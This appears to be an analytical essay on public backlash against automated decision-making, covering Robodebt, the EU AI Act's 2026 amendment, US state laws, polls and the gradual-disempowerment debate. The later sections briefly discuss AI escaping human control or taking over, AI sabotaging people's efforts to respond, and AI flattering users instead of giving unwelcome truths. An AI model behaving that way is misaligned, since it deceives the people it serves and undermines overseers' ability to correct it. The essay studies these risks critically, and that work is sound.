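
British ministers abandoned the exam model and did not try again. When the pandemic forced them to cancel exams in 2021 as well, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The statistics regulator worried that other public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a backlash.

There is little sign that the fear spread to welfare, and the pupils' victory did not protect benefit claimants from other kinds of software. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has since developed models that profile people who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. One checks for possible fraud when claimants ask for an advance.

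The Australian government stopped raising debts from income averages alone. It also accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, as counted by Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system. But officials have not gone back to checking everything by hand. Since late 2020 the agency has filled in many recipients' income reports with figures from employers' payroll software and asked recipients to confirm the amounts. This automates income reporting more than Robodebt did, but uses better data.

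In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the Australian government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between 2022 and 2024. A new law required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically. This was a clearer case of improper delegation than Robodebt, because the fault was the lack of human judgement. It affected far fewer people and caused much less outcry.

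According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch tax authority says it removed dual nationality from its risk model in October 2018 and had deleted the data by mid-2020. The privacy regulator fined the authority €2.7 million in December 2021 for using the data, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). Even so, the second inquiry, which headed one section "It could happen again tomorrow", thought the underlying problems remained.

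California and several other states now require a qualified person to make the final decision to refuse care. But in January 2026 the federal government began a trial in six states of using AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Private companies run the reviews and receive a share of the money Medicare saves. A clinician must approve each refusal, as Cigna's doctors did.

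### The systems nobody hears about

These four cases are famous scandals, so they cannot show how often people rebel against automated decisions. Less famous systems are hard to study. When Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, asked dozens of European cities about software that scores welfare recipients for fraud, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. If researchers can study only the systems that caused scandals, delegation will look more harmful than it usually is.

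In an ordinary year, examiners use statistics from previous years, as well as their own judgement, to decide how many marks a pupil needs for each grade. These statistics can make the difference between an A and a B for thousands of people. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks people trust this process because it is familiar, though few understand it. In 2020, many may have assumed that a machine was taking over a decision that had never involved statistics. The ordinary system seldom provokes protests, and it may deserve that trust, since a pupil's own exam answers count for much more in it.

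A collection of scandals also leaves out cases where resistance succeeded quietly, such as the firms that went without management software because their staff opposed it. Other systems may do serious harm that their victims blame on bad luck. Robodebt could have stayed in this group for much longer if the agency had sent 20,000 letters a year instead of 20,000 a week.

A fairer sample would start with a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew which ones would provoke a backlash. Some governments, including the Dutch, now publish registers of the algorithms they use. Researchers could pick systems from such a register at random, find out how much authority each one has, and look for complaints, lawsuits and protests. Agencies may leave out their most sensitive software, so the sample could still miss important cases. But it would include systems that have a lot of authority and draw no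 backlash, which a collection of scandals leaves out.

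## Do laws follow the visible harm?

In July 2026 the European Union amended its main AI law to ban software that undresses people in pictures and to give companies 16 more months to prepare for rules on AI used in hiring, lending and education. Similarly, almost every US state has a law against deepfakes, but only a few regulate automated decisions. Public anger explains part of the difference, but lawmakers also had practical reasons to treat the two harms differently. California, however, has now restricted the use of software to fire workers.

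### The EU's 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, assesses whether people can repay a loan, marks pupils' work or helps decide who gets public benefits. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the requirements for AI built into products such as toys and lifts by a year, to August 2028.

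Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows which duties now start later. The developer of a high-risk system must look for risks, check the training data for bias and keep technical records. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and overrule it. An organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the training and authority to do this. It must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

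These duties would make it harder for companies to keep human review in name only. If the lender that kept its loan officers were in Europe, it would have to tell applicants about the model. It could also be breaking the law if the officers had neither the training nor the authority to question what they signed.

The amendment treats the two kinds of system very differently:

| | Stand-alone high-risk systems | Nudification systems |
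|---|---|---|
| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Systems already on the market | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly | Covered |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Main reason lawmakers gave | Late standards and the cost to companies | Sexual abuse of women and children |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement reports a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, so the result does not show whether they liked the ban more than the delay. The two members who steered it through Parliament emphasised different parts. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, from the liberal group, said of nudification apps, "They impact real people, overwhelmingly women".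 National governments gave both reasons. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and said the ban protected fundamental values.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in a sexual act, without consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies can still sell general image generators if they have reasonable safeguards against such uses. But the ban leaves out pictures where the intimate parts are covered, so it probably would not reach many of the bikini pictures of women that began the outcry over Grok. Enforcement may also be patchy. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing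 it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The amendment postpones the high-risk duties without repealing them, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. But some systems will escape the duties for much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while a rival launched a month later would have to comply at once. The original Act had a similar exemption for systems older than August 2026, so the delay extends it to products launched in the following 16 months. Many developers will lose the exemption when they redesign their software,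 and systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Why did the EU move at two speeds?

The outcry over Grok cannot have caused the delay. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the delay in November 2025, about a month before users began asking Grok to undress women. The proposal did not include a ban on nudification. Members of Parliament pushed for one after the scandal and made it a condition of any deal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban's start date was less than a year after the first Grok pictures, which is good evidence that visible harm can speed up a law.

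Lawmakers say the reason was that the technical standards were late. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that a company can run. The European standards bodies had not finished writing the standards, and several countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A ban on nudification depends less on such standards.

The delay goes further than this reason requires. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that the Commission first proposed to start the duties once standards were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the governments then made December 2027 the fixed start date. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner. Some of the duties hardly need a technical standard. A bank can tell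 an applicant that a model is assessing her without running an accuracy test. Lawmakers could have kept that duty on schedule, although companies would still have needed guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that was late too.

Industry lobbying probably mattered as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. When negotiators reached a deal, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said companies could "focus on building, not on paperwork". More than 40 civil-society groups had signed a letter against the package in April. Wilson's theory would predict this outcome, because the duties cost each company a lot while the benefits are spread across millions of applicants. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying added, because companies could cite the same missing standards as lawmakers.

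Another possible explanation is that nudification is easier to ban. Hardly anyone defends it, whereas banks and employers want to keep using software to make decisions, and many of their customers benefit. The AI Act's original bans support this explanation. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited some forms of social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. Neither ban followed an outcry comparable to the one over Grok, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone either. Lawmakers can evidently act early against a harm few people have seen if they can identify a specific use they want to ban entirely.

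Finally, European data protection law already restricted significant decisions made solely by software and, where it allowed them, usually let the person ask for a human to intervene. The Schufa ruling on credit scores made it harder to avoid these rules by having a human sign off at the end. Delaying the new duties was therefore less serious than it would have been without these rights. But victims of sexual deepfakes could also rely on existing laws, including data protection law, and a 2024 directive already required EU countries to criminalise the sharing of such images. Existing protection therefore cannot explain why lawmakers added a ban for deepfake victims while postponing duties owed to people subject to automated decisions.

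The outcry over Grok therefore explains the nudification ban fairly well, while late standards and lobbying explain most of the delay to the rules on high-risk systems. Still, the EU did not need mass protests to pass those rules on delegation in 2024, two years before the ban. When companies asked for more time, though, they faced nothing like the anger over Grok.

### Deepfake laws in the United States

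In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Teenage victims had campaigned for it, including Elliston Berry, whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. Versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess their automated decisions, have come before Congress since 2019, but none has become law.

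States have acted on deepfakes too. By mid-2025 the political reference site Ballotpedia counted 47 states with deepfake laws, though some of these laws concern elections rather than sexual images. It is harder to count laws on automated decisions. AI Law Tracker follows almost 1,300 laws, but in July 2026 it still listed a Colorado act that the state had repealed in May. Totals would also be a crude measure, because a deepfake law may only add one offence to a criminal code, while a law on automated decisions can affect every bank, landlord and hospital in a state.

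The federal government has also treated state laws differently according to their subject. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override many of them. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or data center infrastructure, which already angered voters. He made the same exception for laws on how state governments buy and use AI, so visibility cannot explain every choice in the order.

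### Colorado's repeated delays

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the state repealed and replaced it (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the replacement narrower than the original, which never took effect. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) views the change more favorably, saying the state has shifted its attention from the technology to its results.

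The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public services. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main duties it imposes. An organisation must tell people before it uses software in such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data their AI used to refuse a loan.

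Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a refused applicant cannot sue under it. Until 2030, organisations get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

Businesses have kept asking for changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had already promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules instead. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over the earlier law in April. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended.

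Companies and professional advocates have therefore fought over Colorado's law for more than two years without much involvement from the people it would protect. This is close to what Culpepper calls quiet politics. The new law still gives applicants more than they had before, so the companies have not won outright.

### California's unions

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated software used in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used harmless tools, HR Dive reported.

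Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the vetoed bill, introduced another, SB 947, which Crowell & Moring describes as a response to the veto. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. An employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If it relies mainly on software, a person has to corroborate the decision with other relevant information. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version gives personnel files, work samples and interviews with witnesses as examples. Under that version, an employer that could not corroborate the software's output could not use it against the worker.

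The corroboration requirement is meant to prevent nominal human review, because a manager who only signs the software's recommendation has corroborated nothing. An employer could still avoid it by claiming that the software was only one factor among several.

Newsom signed several related bills in September. One keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions, and another requires public school employees to be human. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, after warning Newsom that their support for any presidential campaign would depend on the bills. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 947. Liz Shuler, who leads the national union federation AFL-CIO, said in an announcement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) that the bills would become law despite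 a "massive corporate lobbying campaign".

These laws are evidence that delegation can produce effective opposition, but that opposition has mainly protected people who already have a job. The main rules in SB 947 leave out job applicants, whom SB 7 had covered. One likely reason is that Newsom objected to the breadth of SB 7. Another may be that unions represent workers, while no organisation represents job applicants as a group. Even for workers, the new rules fill only part of a large gap. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the package a breakthrough, but told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that employers had been using algorithmic management with "literally no rules of the road".

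### Does disclosure make delegation visible?

If people ignore delegation because they cannot see it, requiring disclosure should help. New York City tried this with hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to score or rank applicants have had to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it.

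Few employers appear to have disclosed anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or hiding its software.

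The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in about two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Most applicants probably never saw a notice, and those who did might not have reached the right office, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that applicants don't care.

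Public registers of algorithms have had similar trouble. California law requires an inventory of all the high-risk decision systems its agencies use, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). In 2025 nearly 200 state bodies reported that they had none, even though the prison service was using software to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. Britain's register had 33 entries in January 2025, about a year after the government made it compulsory for ministries. The Dutch register has hundreds, which suggests that governments can compile fuller registers if they make the effort.

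The EU will also have a public database of high-risk systems. Developers whose hiring or lending software falls into a high-risk category can exempt it if they decide it poses no significant risk, but they must still register it. The 2026 amendment removed the requirement to publish a short summary of their reasons. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants will find it harder to check whether the exemption makes sense.

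Amsterdam went further than a register with Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, opened it to outside experts and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council objected to the whole idea, a rare case of the people affected opposing delegation before it had harmed them. But the council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead with a pilot. It gave up the project in 2023 only after the model performed badly.

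Some of the newest disclosure requirements cover layoffs, which people can already see. Since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to state in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved, and California has passed a similar law, SB 951. These notices could help dismissed workers trace their job loss to AI, if employers answer candidly. New York State added a checkbox about automation to its layoff forms in March 2025, and no employer ticked it for at least the first few months.

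Colorado will provide a better test of disclosure in 2027, when people refused a loan or a job there start to learn what part software played. If complaints rise sharply, ignorance was a large part of why people had not objected. If not, Olson's explanation, that each person has too little to gain, will be more convincing. The right to a human review could hide some of the discontent, as appeals did with Robodebt.

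### Would more public attention improve the laws?

*Seductive Salience*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that more public attention to AI often produces worse laws, although campaigners usually assume the opposite. AI's effects are hard to trace, so once an issue becomes prominent, people accept the simplest explanation and blame AI for troubles that have other causes. Politicians then attach the issue to causes they already supported. Support for a policy comes to depend much more on things like inflation and the national mood than on whether the policy would work. Leicht concludes that AI policy becomes volatile when AI is politically prominent.

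Leicht thinks large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass without public attention. He also thinks attention works well for blocking things, because people who disagree about everything else can unite to say no. The votes against data centers fit this. But he would keep attention away from policies that need precision, where a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. As an example of what goes wrong, he cites the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to pause data centers, which he considers ineffective and ill-advised.

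Leicht is mainly concerned with jobs and the safety of advanced AI, but rules on automated decisions also need precision. An angry legislature might require a human signature on every refusal, which would create more nominal review. SB 947 instead requires corroboration, a more careful rule that took two attempts and a veto to reach. The unions that won it combined public pressure with detailed bargaining, so public attention and precise rules can go together. The EU's nudification ban, another partial counterexample, followed a scandal, yet lawmakers worked out exceptions for consent, medical images and products with good safeguards. The narrow, easily defined harm may have helped.

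Keeping AI regulation out of public view also has risks. Colorado's law was the sort of technical measure Leicht would keep out of public view, and the state delayed it and then replaced it with a narrower one before it had protected anyone. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will make such gains when public attention is low. Leicht responds that supporters of AI regulation are now well funded, unlike small charities taking on the tobacco industry. He also argues that companies have reason to compromise early because they will face harsher measures once the public is angry.

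He also acknowledges the democratic objection that he is proposing to delay the public's say, and admits that it keeps him up at night. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution during their term, after which voters can judge them on the result. This works best when voters can still reverse what was done in the meantime, which may be difficult with delegation. By the time the EU's duties begin in December 2027, employers and banks will have had another 16 months to buy systems that the rules may not cover for years, and some will have fewer people left who know how to make the decisions.

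## Would people object to delegation in time?

Most Americans say they want humans to stay in control of AI, but researchers disagree about whether people would act on that wish before delegating decisions to it became too hard to reverse. Reversing it requires people who still know how to make those decisions and someone with the authority to put them back in charge.

### What do people mean by human control?

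In an AP-NORC Center poll published in October 2026, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a similar figure for protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

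Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Another poll asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

People can also mean different things by "human control." Some fear that a powerful AI will escape and act against everyone's wishes. Others object when a bank or a welfare office chooses to let software make its decisions. The Fortune article connects the poll with the fear of escape. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

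Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about delegating decisions to AI. Fewer than 1 in 10 would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should play no part at all. The researchers recruited people online instead of drawing a random sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but opposition to letting AI decide by itself is too lopsided for that to matter much.

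In the same survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. The share of people who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That anger could help a campaign against delegation, though the question was about AI in general.

Many people want a human involved even if the human adds nothing to accuracy. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a person, and 81% chose a combination of the two, 14% only a human, and 3% only AI. A hospital could nominally give most of these people what they want by having a doctor sign whatever the AI concluded.

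### What are AI leaders arguing about?

AI companies argued publicly about human control in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought people would eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human), and in many cases should. Mills described the question as whether humans should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

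Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026) and accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026).

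All three men publicly sided with human control. But their statements were about who should govern society if AI surpasses people, and would not stop a bank from using one of their companies' models to decide on loans. According to Castro, Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Refusing someone parole or a loan is harder to classify, because it is both a task and an exercise of power over that person. Gradual disempowerment could happen through many such tasks without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

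On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. That oversight could cover ordinary decisions in public agencies, but his warning was about the most advanced AI. Governments could sign such an agreement and still use software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate.

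The two concerns need different remedies. To prevent an AI from escaping control, a government might require safety tests or limit how companies train their models. A model that scores loan applications can pass every such test and still determine who gets a loan, because the lender wants it to. Limiting that kind of delegation requires rules like California's, under which a manager must corroborate the software's recommendation before dismissing someone. Public concern about escape might still help pass such rules, since politicians can use the same slogan for both.

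### Is a slow change easier to stop?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about timing. It argues that an AI takeover, or a coup by people using AI, might become obvious only when it was too late, and that a powerful opponent would be resisting any response. By contrast, a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study it as it happened, and they could ask AI for help, provided it wasn't sabotaging their work. The essay therefore concludes that much of the work on this problem can wait.

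The author also expects people to have more reason to act as the problem grows. If even presidents and the heads of AI companies were losing power, they would want to stop it, and perhaps only a few dozen people would need to agree. They would have AI advisers to warn them and help them negotiate.

Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments. Kulveit doubts that formal power will continue to bring real power. For example, Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. The example suggests that people who are losing power do notice and resist, but that their resistance can fail.

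David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar point to the interviewer Robert Wilbin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, and they could see what was happening. They still missed out on most of the new wealth. Seeing a change early did not give them a way to keep their position. (Their decline may have been good for everyone else, so the comparison says more about how power shifts than about whether the shift is bad.)

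Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse. Someone with a job can recover from losing her savings, but someone whose state pension stops may have no other income and no labour to withhold. People who wait to object until AI has replaced most work would therefore be in a weaker position than people who object now.

The essay's author asks why the three could not reinforce one another in the opposite direction. People who own most of the wealth can pay for media that serve them and support politicians who protect their property. The objection is fair because feedback can preserve a good situation as well as destroy it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a further reason to expect a decline, and theirs is that institutions will no longer depend on human labour.

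The two sides also disagree about whether AI would give honest warnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling models that tell unwelcome truths. A few people continue to warn of disaster, and everyone else takes the warnings as an attack. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still thinks it unlikely, because companies need AI to be truthful about anything they can check. One of the paper's defenders asked why political leaders already listen to bad advisers so often.

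Past revolts give the optimists limited support. Robodebt lasted almost three years after the public outcry. Understanding a problem is only part of stopping it, and even a perfect explanation of Robodebt from an AI in January 2017 would not have given welfare recipients more political influence.

AI might help more by reducing the time it takes to object. In the earlier example of borrowers who were each overcharged $6, joining a campaign was worth 6 cents to a borrower and took time worth $50. AI would have to cut that time by a factor of more than 800 to make joining worthwhile. A program that found the overcharge and filed a complaint without being asked might come close. But the lender could also use AI to answer the complaints, and thousands might then never reach a person with the authority to change anything.

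### How skills disappear

The lender that kept its loan officers can hand decisions back to them only while some of them can still judge an application. Suppose it starts with 20 such officers, and 15% of those remaining leave each year. Their replacements learn only to sign what the model recommends. After five years about nine of the original officers remain, and after ten years about four.

The Dutch tax authority had used its risk model for about six years when the courts stopped supporting its harshest repayment rule. After a delay that long, the lender would still have seven or eight people who could train the others. It could also hire experienced officers from its competitors, unless those competitors had delegated their decisions too. Whether an objection comes too late therefore depends partly on how many organisations delegate at the same time.

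Sahoo thinks the public's attention to other problems makes this loss of skill worse. He calls the preference for visible crises over invisible risks "policy myopia", and he describes three mechanisms by which it could end human control in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can:

1. **Salience capture.** AI systems choose which news and complaints people see, and favour whatever provokes the strongest reaction. Governments then spend their money and time on whatever is most visible, even if they know another problem is more serious.
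2. **Capacity cascade.** Each crisis takes staff and money from the offices that try to prevent problems. Experts move to emergency work or leave, and eventually nobody is able to plan ahead or question what the AI recommends.
3. **Value lock-in.** The AI continues to pursue the values that people gave it at the start. When people's values change, nobody has the skill or standing to change the system's goals.

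When everything is an emergency, human deliberation looks slow beside AI, so officials delegate more. Their skills then fade, and they have to delegate even more. People would still vote and officials would still sign budgets, but AI would have decided what the budgets contained.

If Sahoo is right, a backlash against layoffs could both distract people from delegation and encourage it by making governments hurry. Neither Olson nor Culpepper considered this possible drawback of visible protest.

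The cases known so far show little sign of this. The EU's 2026 amendment looks like salience capture, but the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules before the Grok scandal. In Australia, public anger over Robodebt led to a royal commission that recommended letting outside experts inspect the government's algorithms. Anger over a visible harm can evidently increase a country's ability to question automated decisions. Sahoo's theory concerns a future in which AI controls much more of what people see, so these cases do not refute it.

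### Where the 15 to 35 years come from

A mathematical model in Sahoo's paper predicts that institutions will lose the ability to recover human control within 15–20 years. Formal ways to challenge decisions, together with some protection for important but unpopular spending, would extend this to 25–35 years. These figures follow from numbers he chose, and nobody has measured an institution losing control over such a period.

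The central equation gives an institution's capacity to question and change the AI's recommendations, C, from one year to the next:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. δ is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating everything, and α is an extra yearly loss when people do not use their skills. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. If an institution delegates half its decisions and its staff's skills go unused, it loses 4% + 9% = 13% of its capacity each year. A capacity of 100 falls to 87 after one year and about 12 after fifteen. In the full model, D also rises as capacity falls, which speeds up the decline.

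Below some threshold, Sahoo assumes, rebuilding human capacity would cost so much compared with using AI that no institution would pay for it. The time until an institution reaches that threshold depends heavily on the two loss rates:

| Yearly loss from delegation (δ) | Yearly loss from disuse (α) | Years until the loss is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

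Sahoo acknowledges that the timing varies greatly but is reassured that all three versions end the same way. They do so because the equation has no term for hiring experts, training staff or bringing decisions back, so capacity can never rise. The result shows what happens if people delegate and never respond, but the dispute is about whether they would respond.

The evidence for the loss rates is also weak. Sahoo supports a loss of 10–15% a year by citing research in which people relying on AI became 10–15% worse at correcting it each month, but even 10% a month would compound to about 72% a year. For the fading of unused skills, he cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which is about short-term memory, not professional skill.

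He tests the capacity cascade against the US federal budget. By his count, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. He says its share of total federal spending fell from about 86% to about 52%. Those percentages cannot be right, since the government spent more than $2.7 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if spending on prevention fell that much, the figures don't show whether officials delegated more decisions to software as a result.

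The model is more useful for showing what to watch for than for forecasting. Based on it, Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for people, even when AI would make them faster or better, so that people keep the ability to make them. He would also protect the budgets of offices that work on long-term problems, so that a crisis could not drain them. Both measures would cost money every year to guard against a loss that might never come.

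### Would people revolt anyway?

In an August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička mainly objects that they describe where society might end up without adequately specifying the social mechanisms that would take it there or turn it back. He discusses several such mechanisms, including how people interpret new technology, how they organise for and against it, and how early choices become hard to reverse.

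One of these mechanisms is reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Reactance is a reason to expect resistance to delegation itself. The Luddite example gives no such reason, because the Luddites were defending their livelihoods. A warehouse worker might well feel reactance if software started timing her breaks, but a loan applicant probably would not feel it if software judged her application, because she never had any say in who judged it. Reactance would therefore lead to more resistance from people who take orders from software than from people who are assessed by it.

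Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because their laws and institutions differ so much. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a global and permanent loss of influence. A country that kept people in charge of its welfare system would show others that this was still possible, and could help them train new staff. It would help less in markets where companies compete across borders and those that delegate have lower costs.

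Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for the point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that people may change the course of AI before that point, just because they expect it. The argument about superintelligence in November suggests that people can fight over AI that does not exist yet, and Americans have voted against data centers that nobody had built. But people need something striking to anticipate. A slow decline in the number of loan officers who read the files is harder to imagine and fear than a superintelligence that rules the world.

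Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly "out of the blue". He sees this as a reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, but it could also mean that people would object too late. If the revolt came after ten years, the lender in the example would have four people left who could do the job. Governments might also use AI to suppress unrest, and Jedlička notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He compares AI with fossil fuels, whose worst effects became clear only when whole economies depended on them.

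### Signs that objections are coming too late

Sahoo suggests several things to measure. Each could also change for harmless reasons:

| Measure | Worrying change | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time people need to decide, compared with AI | The gap widens | Computers became faster |
| How long experts stay in jobs that prevent problems | They leave sooner | Other employers pay more |
| How often people challenge the AI's recommendations | Challenges become rarer | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
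| Whether institutions can coordinate without AI | They find it harder | They have had no need to practise |

He also proposes watching for policies that drift towards goals nobody endorsed. This drift would be the hardest to measure, because voters disagree about goals and governments often disappoint them even without AI.

The rate of challenges is probably the most useful of these, but it needs a check on how many mistakes people are missing. Very few of UnitedHealth's patients appealed, for example, although most of those appeals succeeded, according to the families' lawyers. An organisation could check its reviewers by giving them old cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If they caught 40 of 50 errors one year and 10 of 50 similar errors three years later, better software could not explain the drop.

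A more direct test would be to make some decisions without the software. A lender could give its officers 200 past applications each year, hide the model's recommendations, and record how quickly and accurately the officers judged them. If they got slower and less accurate every year, the lender would know that it was losing the ability to return these decisions to its staff, even if no customer had complained.

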